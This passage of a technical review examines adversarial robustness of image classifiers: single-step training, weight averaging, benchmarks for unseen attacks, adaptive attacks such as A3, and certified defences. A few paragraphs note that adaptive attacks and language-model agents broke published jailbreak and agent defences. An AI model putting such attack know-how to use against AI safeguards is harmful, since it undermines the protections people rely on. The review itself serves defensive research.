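The ranking of training methods depends on which attack is used to test them. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET had higher accuracy than PGD training with averaged weights under 20-step PGD (56.12% against 54.28%), but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Another single-step method, SSAT, had 51.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD could therefore make a single-step method look better than PGD training when it isn't.

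Training methods also differ in how much memory they need. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from stored perturbations, scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10 and 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet. But on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.57 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET.

The benchmark also trains every method for 100 epochs, which may not be the best use of time for PGD. PGD could have completed about 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds that LIET took. Wong and colleagues' experiments showed that PGD training can do well on a short schedule, so the two methods' results could be closer at equal training time than they are in the table.

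### Runs that fail and settings that don't transfer

ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across its three runs. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those figures, so a defender who trained a single network might get a good one or a nearly useless one. ELLE varied much less on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

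NuAT, which limits how much an attack changes the model's scores across a whole batch, has the opposite pattern. It was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.39 points, and its robust accuracy was only about half that of PGD training with averaged weights.

The strength of NuAT's penalty may be the cause. Pan's new method uses the same kind of penalty, and it reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the strength that suited CIFAR-10. After Pan weakened the penalty and adjusted a second one, the method reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD training. It also reached 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 19.77% for PGD training, and nearly matched PGD training on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 run takes about 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

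Pan chose the penalty strengths in small searches on each dataset and lists the trial settings by their accuracy under AutoAttack. He took the PGD results from the benchmark without further tuning. Some of the lead may therefore come from tuning, and the 1.05 hours don't include the searches.

### What weight averaging contributes

Averaging the weights raised PGD training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points, more than twice the gap between N-FGSM and PGD with averaging. It added about 1% to the training time and lowered clean accuracy by three points. Pan and Yao say that they averaged the weights for every method, but they also list PGD without averaging. Anyone who compared LIET with that row would wrongly conclude that LIET was 5.7 points better than PGD training.

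Averaging the weights also gives single-step methods some protection against collapse. Pan's network collapsed within 75 batches, and the new weights from that many batches make up less than 4% of the average. Pan checked the benchmark's published logs and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. In seven of them, the average stayed robust until training ended. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did, which still left plenty of good copies to choose from. The protection was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs he could check.

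This helps to explain why plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark but zero in earlier experiments. The benchmark tests each method together with averaging and selecting the best copy. A defender who leaves these out can't expect the same results.

### Harder datasets and other networks

The results for PathMNIST in *SORA* are much less favourable to single-step training, although the limit is again 8/255:

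| Training | Passes per weight update | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 77.62% | 50.70% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| SORA | 2 | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| Free | 1 | 70.35% | 31.62% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 60.34% | 1.03% |

SORA has the best clean accuracy but is 15 points less robust than ten-step PGD training. Adding a second attack step takes one more pass and improves robustness by five points over SORA. N-FGSM works well on CIFAR-10 but collapses here. The paper reports that a search found no settings for the older methods that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

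A dataset that is hard for one method isn't necessarily hard for another. On TissueMNIST, a second medical dataset, N-FGSM reached 48.15%, almost the same as the 48.56% for ten-step PGD training, while random-start FGSM scored 0.12%. Small changes to the network can also affect the result. On Tiny-ImageNet, random-start FGSM reached 14.95% with one kind of 18-layer residual network and zero with a closely related one.

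Vision transformers seem less prone to the collapse, but it can still occur. With a small transformer on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training reached 21.91%, about the same as two-step PGD training. On PathMNIST, FGSM training reached 8.02%, compared with 43.09% for two-step PGD.

### Larger limits and other norms

Single-step training becomes less reliable as the perturbation limit grows, because the loss has to stay close to a straight line over a longer distance. Zhao and colleagues compared the robust accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs and ended at zero. NuAT was stable and finished with 18.06% under AutoAttack. Their own penalty on outlying weights did best when combined with FGSM-MEP, finishing with 22.21%. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from an average of earlier perturbations.

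Their comparison has no PGD-trained network, so it doesn't show how much protection the cheaper methods gave up.

These results all come from $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and one-step training against $\ell_1$ attacks is likely to be harder. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 12 can change 100 pixel values by 0.12 each, nearly four times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. The loss is less likely to stay linear over changes that large, so a single step should miss the worst point more often. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps when they trained against three norms.

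Training against several norms adds a further risk. Croce and Hein's rule, described earlier, chooses the attack for each batch according to the network's current error. If the training attacks have only one step and the network collapses against one of them, its measured error under that attack falls. The rule would then choose that attack less often, even though the network had lost its protection. The defender would have to run a multi-step check in every norm to detect this. Automated searches that rank candidates by their accuracy under FGSM can rank a candidate too highly for the same reason.

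### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would give every method the same total computing time, including tuning, and apply weight averaging to each. PGD could stay within that time by using fewer epochs or fewer steps. The test would cover PathMNIST as well as the usual datasets, perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255, and networks trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and all three together. AutoAttack would measure robustness in each norm.

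It would also need many more runs, because an average over three seeds is a poor guide to how often a method fails. As Pan points out, four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. By the same calculation, it takes 29 runs without a collapse to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. At the benchmark's speeds on CIFAR-10, 29 runs would take about 21 hours for LIET and 57 hours for PGD, so a single graphics card could do both in just over three days.

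If a single-step method matched PGD on every dataset and threat model and rarely collapsed, defenders could safely use it instead. If it fell behind only at larger perturbation limits or on datasets like PathMNIST, they would need to run a short multi-step trial on their own data before choosing it.

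## Does protection extend to attack families left out of training or search?

A general defence has to work against kinds of attack that its designers never used. Researchers test this by leaving some attack families out while they build the defence, then running those attacks on the finished version. In one such test on CIFAR-10, networks trained against a single attack still classified about half of all pictures correctly on average across twelve attacks. But when the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each picture, accuracy fell below 10%.

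### Attacks used to choose a defence

An attack family is unseen only if it is left out of model selection as well as training. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as known if the defender uses information about it to choose a model. If an architecture search trains candidates with FGSM and picks the winner by its score on five attacks, all five therefore count as known.

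When the winning defence is tested on the same five attacks used in the search, part of its score may be luck, because the search picked the highest of many noisy results. Testing on new pictures can correct for that, but it doesn't show whether the defence protects against a sixth attack that works differently and played no part in the search's scores.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, provide a real example of how selection can mislead. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes. They then ran six held-out attacks: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to the picture's JPEG encoding, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a textured pattern called Gabor noise. The scores below give a network's accuracy as a percentage of what training against the test attack itself achieves:

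| $\ell_\infty$ training limit (brightness levels) | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A defender who chose by the $\ell_\infty$ score would pick a limit of 16, which does almost five points worse on the held-out attacks than a limit of 4. The two scores rise together at first, so $\ell_\infty$ robustness is some guide to robustness against other attacks. Raising the limit beyond about 8 improves the $\ell_\infty$ score but lowers the held-out score.

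### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues called their benchmark ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen attacks". In a later revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded it to 19 attacks, all with the same form:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

The function $A$ applies an effect to the picture $x$, and $\delta$ is a list of the effect's settings. In the snow attack, for example, the settings control the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD adjusts them to make the model fail.

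Eight of the nineteen attacks count towards the main score, and defenders may not use them. They may use the other eleven to tune a defence or test it more fully. Each attack has three strengths, and the main score is the average accuracy across the eight attacks at the middle strength. People labelled 91.2% of these attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones, so the attacks mostly leave the content recognisable.

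With random settings, an ordinary 50-layer residual network averaged 55.2% and an $\ell_2$-trained one 43.2%. With optimised settings, the ranking reversed, as the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the $\ell_2$-trained one to 13.9%. A test that used only random snow and pixelation would therefore mislead a defender who expects deliberate attacks.

The table shows some of the best ImageNet models along with three 50-layer residual networks. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report union accuracy, but it can't be higher than the accuracy under the single most damaging attack:

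| Model | Unaltered | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |
| Vision transformer, $\ell_\infty$-trained | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, $\ell_\infty$-trained | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| Residual, $\ell_2$-trained | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
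| Residual, $\ell_\infty$-trained | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| Residual, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% (kaleidoscope) |

The kaleidoscope attack lays coloured polygons over the picture. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2% accuracy across the attacks, but the JPEG attack alone fools it on essentially every picture.

DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, leads the table without adversarial training, but its lead may not be real. Its accuracy was 15.3% under an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, but two stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack reduced this to zero. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its PGD accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, which suggests that PGD was optimising poorly. The eight main attacks also use ordinary PGD, so a better optimiser might lower DINOv2's average considerably.

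Kaufmann and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, on which the most robust multi-attack method they tried was MNG. For each training picture, MNG draws one of the three norm-bounded attacks at random. It also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean, attacked and noisy copies, with a second network generating the noise. MNG averaged 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for $\ell_\infty$ training. (The main text of the paper compares MNG with an $\ell_2$-trained network at 21.4%, which makes the gain look much larger.)

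Part of even the smaller gain may come from extra data. The MNG network's clean accuracy of 88.9% matches that of a version on MultiRobustBench's leaderboard trained with additional images. Extra data helps on this benchmark. Networks of the same size that were trained on 50 million generated images against a single norm averaged 51.2% when trained with $\ell_2$ attacks and 51.5% with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, slightly better than MNG.

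### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench covers nine types of attack on CIFAR-10: attacks bounded in each of the three norms, StAdv, ReColor, elastic warping, two kinds of change to the JPEG encoding, and attacks limited by perceptual distance. It uses 20 strengths of each, for 180 attacks in total, and also includes the case of no attack. The strengths go well beyond the usual limits, up to about 25/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.5 for $\ell_2$.

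Raw accuracy would be hard to compare across such different attacks, because nothing does well against the strongest ones. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack $P$ by the accuracy $\text{acc}^*(P)$ of an 18-layer network trained specifically against it:

$$\text{average score}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{worst-case score}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

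Suppose a model scores 45% under one attack where the specialist scores 60%, and 2% under another where the specialist scores 40%. As percentages of the specialist's score, these are 75 and 5, so the average score is 40 and the worst-case score is 5.

Dai and colleagues ranked 16 models both ways. The two leaderboards have no model in common in their top three:

| Leaderboard | Defence | Clean accuracy | Score |
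|---|---|---|---|
| Average | MNG with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | $\ell_2$ training with a million generated pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | MNG without extra data | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | Perceptual training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | 2.47 |

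A specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a worst-case score of 3.30 means that some attack leaves the model with an accuracy of at most 3.3%. Guessing at random among ten classes would give 10%. (The 3.3% in the 2024 position paper on resilience seems to be this ratio and not an accuracy.)

The average score includes attack families seen in training. MNG trained on all three norms, which supply three of the nine attack types, although its training limits covered only about 9% of the tests. The $\ell_2$-trained model gives better evidence about unseen families, because it trained on one norm and came within 2.4 points of the leader. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average scores were 38.48 on elastic attacks alone and 50.35 on StAdv, from different models.

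Dai and colleagues also found two changes to training with a perceptual limit that raised the average score without a similar gain in the worst-case score. Adding a million generated pictures significantly raised the average, to 69.14, but hardly changed the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because resistance to elastic attacks got worse while resistance to the others improved.

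In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still used the same nine attacks and 20 strengths. It also had a column for computation, which would help readers tell whether a defence did better because of its method or because it used more computation.

### Twelve attacks on networks trained against one

In their 2025 study of updates, Dai and colleagues tested twelve attacks: ImageNet-UA's eight main attacks, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, StAdv and ReColor. They trained each CIFAR-10 network against only one norm, so the other eleven attacks were new to it. They chose the best epoch using only the known attack, which kept the other eleven held out.

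Some networks were also trained with the penalty that Dai and colleagues used in their updates, which is based on how much an attack changes the class scores. Others were trained with a version that measures the change under random noise instead, which takes less compute because it needs no gradient steps.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered | Average of twelve | Lowest of twelve | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
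| $\ell_2$ | None | 91.08% | 44.25% | 0.79% (StAdv) | 0.10% |
| $\ell_2$ | Attack | 89.57% | 48.92% | 17.44% (StAdv) | 5.94% |
| $\ell_2$ | Uniform noise | 88.34% | 49.16% | 22.57% (pixelation) | 6.23% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | None | 85.53% | 48.66% | 6.34% (StAdv) | 1.31% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Attack | 83.18% | 50.02% | 19.50% (StAdv) | 5.52% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Uniform noise | 78.04% | 51.63% | 26.57% (pixelation) | 8.36% |
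| $\ell_\infty$ | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 52.06% | 26.04% (pixelation) | 6.28% |

The averages differ by less than eight points, while the best union accuracy is more than 80 times the worst. Even the best is only 8.36%, the share of pictures that the $\ell_\infty$ network with uniform noise classified correctly under all twelve attacks. It classified at least a quarter correctly under each attack alone, but different attacks fooled it on different pictures.

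Most of the improvement from uniform noise was against StAdv, where accuracy rose from 6.34% to 42.25%, while accuracy under the training attack fell from 50.98% to 40.59%. A search that ranked candidates by $\ell_\infty$ accuracy would therefore reject the network with the highest union accuracy in the table.

Choosing the penalty's strength could leak information about the held-out attacks into this test. Dai and colleagues tried several strengths, but a real defender would have to choose one without seeing how the network does against the other eleven attacks. ImageNet-UA's eleven spare attacks would be useful for making that choice.

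Training on a second attack family doesn't always help with a third. In the update sequence, the $\ell_2$-trained network had 28.41% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. After an update on $\ell_2$ and StAdv, this fell to 14.38%, but accuracy under ReColor rose from 44.94% to 51.08%. The network had not yet trained on either $\ell_\infty$ or ReColor attacks. With the attack penalty, the same update reduced $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 34.00% to 15.36%.

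### Which number matters for which attacker

The $\ell_\infty$ network with uniform noise classifies 51.63% of pictures correctly on average across unfamiliar attacks, but its union accuracy is only 8.36%. The average applies to an attacker limited to one attack, while union accuracy applies to one who can try every attack on each picture and who therefore succeeds about nine times out of ten.

The average suits a defender who faces many unrelated attackers, each using one method without checking whether it works on this model. If some methods are more common than others, the defender should weight them:

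$$\text{expected accuracy}=\sum_i p_i\,\text{acc}_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use method $i$. An attacker who knows the model's weakest point and always exploits it brings accuracy down to the lowest figure, here 26.57%. One who can try all twelve attacks on each picture, and submit whichever succeeds, brings it down to the union accuracy. Attackers with full access to the model can do exactly that on their own computers, so union accuracy is the right measure for the white-box threat model that most of these experiments assume.

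An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who uses one method at random and needs to fool the model on only one of five pictures would succeed about 96% of the time against a model with 51.63% average accuracy.

Both measures depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. Adding an easy attack raises the average. Without the Glitch attack, which shifts colours in horizontal bars, the plain $\ell_2$ network's average would be 41.0% instead of 44.25%. Union accuracy never rises as attacks are added, and one attack that no model can resist would push it close to zero for every model. MultiRobustBench's ratios correct for this, but its worst-case score still depends on a single attack for the whole dataset, so it doesn't capture an attacker who picks a different attack for each picture. A benchmark should report accuracy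 under each attack, along with the average, the lowest accuracy and the union accuracy.

### What the automated searches tested

The main results for searches over image classifiers don't show whether protection extends to unseen attack families. Liu and Jin's architecture search and CAS were both tested on the same attacks they used for selection or training. The results for A2, LAS-AT and Mendes and colleagues' settings search are all for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

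NERO-Net came closer, because it led under $\ell_2$ attacks after a search that used only FGSM. But this tests a change of norm, and both norms allow small changes to pixel values. Attacks that warp or recolour the image would be a much stronger test.

In the work on language-model agents, HARD's results don't show how a defence evolved on one type of attack performs against another. Zhang and Yang's test in new scenarios used adapted versions of an attack that was already part of the search.

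Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their agents' defences on a held-out family of jailbreaks, and the defences beat the untrained model. This is good evidence that an automatically designed defence can work against attacks beyond those used to select it. It doesn't show that search was necessary, since ordinary training on a wide mixture of jailbreaks might have done as well.

### The missing experiment

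A direct test would run a search on some attack families, freeze the result, and measure it on the rest. The 19 ImageNet-UA attacks would be enough to do this on CIFAR-10:

1. Group the attacks by how they alter a picture. Elastic warping, a whirlpool effect and an attack that slides blocks around all move pixels, for example, so they belong together.
2. Hold back one whole group, and let the search use the others for training and for scoring candidates.
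3. Freeze the architecture, weights and settings.
4. Run the held-back group once on unused pictures, with strong optimisers, and report the average, the lowest accuracy and the union.
5. Start again with a different group held back, until every group has had its turn.

The search should be compared with two baselines that get the same total computation, counting all failed trials. The first, random search, would draw candidates from the same options and keep the one with the best score, which would show whether the search algorithm does better than picking candidates at random. The second would train one standard network on the same families, with a randomly chosen attack for each batch. If 100 GPU-hours are available, the search might use 80 for trials and 20 for final training, while the second baseline could use all 100 for a larger network or a longer run.

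All three should use the same training pictures. Otherwise, extra data could decide the comparison, as it may have done for MNG.

The final test doesn't take enough computation to justify leaving it out. At the benchmark's CIFAR-10 settings, the eight main attacks together take 400 gradient steps per picture, or 4 million for 10,000 pictures. One epoch of ten-step PGD training takes 550,000 passes, so testing all eight attacks at one strength needs about as much computation as seven epochs of training.

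The number of families is a more serious limit. With 10,000 pictures and a union accuracy of 8%, the standard error is only about 0.3 points. But if the 19 attacks form six groups, the experiment has six examples of an unfamiliar family, and more pictures won't change that. A search that beat both baselines on five or six of the families would be promising. If it beat them only on average, because of one large gain, the defender would have little reason to expect a similar gain against the next new attack.

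The held-back attacks also lose their value with use. Once researchers revise their defences in response to the results, those attacks have influenced selection and are no longer unseen. Croce and colleagues recognised a similar danger for RobustBench, where new defences might adapt too closely to AutoAttack, so they invite outside evaluations. For a benchmark of unseen families, an independent group could keep some attacks private, run them on each frozen defence, and replace them after a few uses.

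## Does an automated defence survive an attacker who adapts?

An attacker who can see a finished defence can design an attack specifically for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. This is sceptics' main objection to automated defence, because the attacker moves last and can also use search. The image defences found by search, described earlier, mostly faced standard attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack. Among the defences for language-model agents, HARD's lead over handcrafted rules almost disappeared when an attacking model could keep rewriting its prompt, and new attack searches repeatedly broke the early defences in the privacy simulations.

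### How a search can select hidden gradients

PGD can fail because a network's gradients are zero or misleading, as it did on Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks. This is gradient hiding.

Suppose an input is a single number that the attacker may change by up to 8 levels. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the attacker wins once it falls below zero. Three networks respond differently to a change of $a$:

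| Network | Margin | PGD from $a=0$ | Attack that compares outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5-a$ | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | $5-a$, rounded to a whole number | Fails | Succeeds |
| C | $5-0.5a$ | Fails | Fails |

Against A, three PGD steps of 2 reach $a=6$, where the margin is −1 and the answer is wrong. B gives the same wrong answer at $a=6$, but its rounded margin is flat around the starting point, so the slope is zero and PGD never moves. An attacker who tries $a=2$ against B sees the margin drop from 5 to 3 and learns to increase $a$. Only C is robust, with a margin of 1 even at $a=8$.

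A search that scores candidates with PGD can't distinguish B from C, and will choose B if its clean accuracy is slightly better. AutoAttack would probably catch B because it includes Square Attack. But for any fixed set of attacks, there could be a defence that happens to defeat all of them.

### Thirteen broken defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. Four of their results on CIFAR-10 show how varied the fixes were:

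| Defence | Claimed accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the slope over many nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Remove a numerically unstable step |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Larger steps, more of them, and a second type of attack |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% | A better loss function |

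The ensemble's $\ell_\infty$ limit was 0.01, and the others' was about 8/255.

The k-winners-take-all network is designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. The successful attack used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average gradient at each of 100 steps, or 2 million samples per picture.

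The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture plain grey. No classifier can do that well on identical grey pictures, so the attack must have been failing. An automated search could check for this warning sign.

From these cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken every defence. That is good evidence against relying on one fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a search over many attacks. Some of their work was tuning. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. The detectors were harder to automate against, because someone had to notice that the original attack was raising several detectors' scores when it only needed to fool one.

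### A3 searches for the attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, turned the experts' techniques into a search space. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, is unrelated to the safety agent of the same name. It combines three kinds of component:

- **Attacks and their settings.** These include PGD, FGSM, AutoAttack's components and an attack that estimates slopes from outputs, with choices such as the number of steps and restarts.
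- **Changes to the network.** A3 can remove a layer that blocks gradients, or replace it with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. It uses the altered network only to make adversarial examples, then tests them on the real one.
- **Loss functions.** The attack can aim for any wrong answer or a particular one, or try to match the scores of an unaltered picture from another class.

A3 first tries every possible change to the network with a default attack and keeps the best. It then tests 64 attack configurations on 100 pictures and keeps the best 16, retests those on 200 pictures and keeps the best four, and retests those on 400 pictures to choose one. It repeats this search on the pictures that the chosen attack failed to fool, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

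Yao and colleagues tested A3 on 24 defences and compared it with AutoAttack. On ten of them, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The five leading adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 63% under AutoAttack, and A3 changed those scores by less than 0.1 points. AutoAttack may already be close to the worst case for these models. A3's search space may also lack attacks that would break them, since every attack it found against them was a variation on one of AutoAttack's.

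For three defences, Yao and colleagues also compared A3 with attacks that experts had designed by hand and that weren't in its search space:

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 | Handcrafted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a detector for attacked inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on noise and distance to the boundary | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

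The experts did better each time when A3 could use only three attacks. When it could use eight, A3 overtook them on the first defence, reaching 26.87%. Yao and colleagues say that they automated only part of the process, and that inventing new kinds of attack still takes a person.

The result can depend heavily on the attacker's computing time. On another k-winners-take-all network, tested at 4/255, accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the attack found by A3's standard search. With a much larger time limit per picture, A3 cut accuracy to 17.70%. That attack took 38 hours to run, compared with 100 minutes for the standard one, so a defender who ran only the standard attack would have thought the network was robust.

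### Language models on the attacking side

Language models may be able to do the part that A3 leaves to people, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what an attacker could automate today, because coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

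In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks could also get past many published defences for language models. A March 2026 study showed that an automated process could discover new attacks on these models.

### Attack ensembles with a fixed budget

A current way to measure robustness is to build a set of complementary attacks and decide in advance how much computation they may use. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. If four pictures need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels, accuracy is 75% at a limit of 4 and 50% at a limit of 8.

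An algorithm decides how to divide the budget. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever run, or extension of a run, improves the result most per query. A query is one forward or one backward pass. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture using 17 models, then tested them on 13 other defences. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack at the usual limits:

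| Norm | Defences on which the ensemble did at least as well | Average further drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $\ell_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The ensemble is therefore slightly weaker than AutoAttack for $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most of the automated searches used. Its main advantage is that it covers all perturbation limits. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking, which supports the earlier warning about searching at a single attack strength.

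All the attacks in the ensemble use gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, the ensemble can't properly evaluate defences that hide gradients. A defender would have to add attacks that use only the model's outputs before trusting the ensemble to score defences in a search.

### Putting the attack search inside the defence search

Supporters of automated defence can reply that defenders can use these attack tools too. If the search scored every candidate with A3 or an ensemble of attacks, network B in the earlier example would no longer look as good as C. A2 already learns its attacks during training, but within a narrow set of options.

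Scoring each candidate defence with strong attacks takes a lot of computation. An ensemble of attacks that makes 4,000 queries on each of 1,000 pictures needs the equivalent of 2 million forward-and-backward passes. Liu and Jin's architecture search used 300,000 passes to train each candidate, so scoring would take nearly seven times as long as training. As in the searches for training settings, the defender could use quick attacks to draw up a shortlist of candidates, then run the strong attacks only on those.

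The ensembles suggest a way for the search to use even fewer queries. Extra queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy, so the search can safely reject a candidate whose accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below the current best model's accuracy after 12,000 at every limit. A candidate that looks good after 4,000 queries still needs further testing, because its accuracy may collapse later.

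An attacker can still adapt to the finished defence, even if the search used stronger attacks to score candidates. A defence selected for resisting A3 may have weaknesses that A3 is particularly bad at finding, so the defender still needs to run a new attack search after the defence is finished.

### Certificates that cover every norm

A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, so it holds against an attacker who adapts within that limit, even with a method nobody has invented yet. Hiding a network's gradients doesn't help it earn a certificate, because the proof doesn't rely on an attack failing.

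Most certificates cover one norm. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, trained networks that they could certify for every $l_p$ norm with $p\geq 1$ at once. They used the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions within which the scores change linearly.

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6 at an input with two values. Within the region around that input, raising the first value by one unit adds 0.3 to the lead, and raising the second by one unit subtracts 0.4. An attacker who lowers the first value and raises the second by $t$ each reduces the lead by $0.7t$, so the nearest wrong answer is about 0.86 away in $\ell_\infty$. In $\ell_1$ the best attack changes only the second value, and the distance is 1.5. If the region ends 0.5 away in $\ell_\infty$, the calculation guarantees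 only 0.5, because the scores may behave differently beyond the edge.

Because the scores are linear within a region, the reasoning behind Croce and Hein's quick fine-tuning applies there exactly, and guarantees for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ imply one for every norm in between. If the $\ell_1$ guarantee $\varepsilon_1$ is a whole multiple of the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee $\varepsilon_\infty$, the formula simplifies to

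$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_1^{1/p}\,\varepsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

With $\varepsilon_1=2$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=2/255$, this gives an $\ell_2$ guarantee of about 0.125. Croce and Hein therefore train the network with a penalty on region edges and decision boundaries that come too close to a picture in either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance. They then check the trained network with existing verification methods.

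The table compares their network with one adversarially trained on all three norms. The last two columns give union accuracy, first as the share of pictures that survived every attack and then as the share with a proof:

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial, three norms | 99.2% | 95.1% | 0% |
| MNIST | Croce and Hein | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
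| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, three norms | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Croce and Hein | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the certified network's true union accuracy on these test pictures is between 35.4% and 36.2%, so a stronger attack would lower the measured accuracy by less than one point. The adversarially trained network may be more robust, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 42.9%. A search that scored candidates by certified accuracy would therefore favour networks that are easy to verify, and could reject more robust ones.

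The guarantees are also narrow. The CIFAR-10 limits were 2 for $\ell_1$, 0.1 for $\ell_2$ and 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$, between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones. The network misclassified nearly half of all unaltered pictures. The proof does not cover larger changes of other kinds, such as warping and colour shifts.

### Equal budgets and fresh attacks

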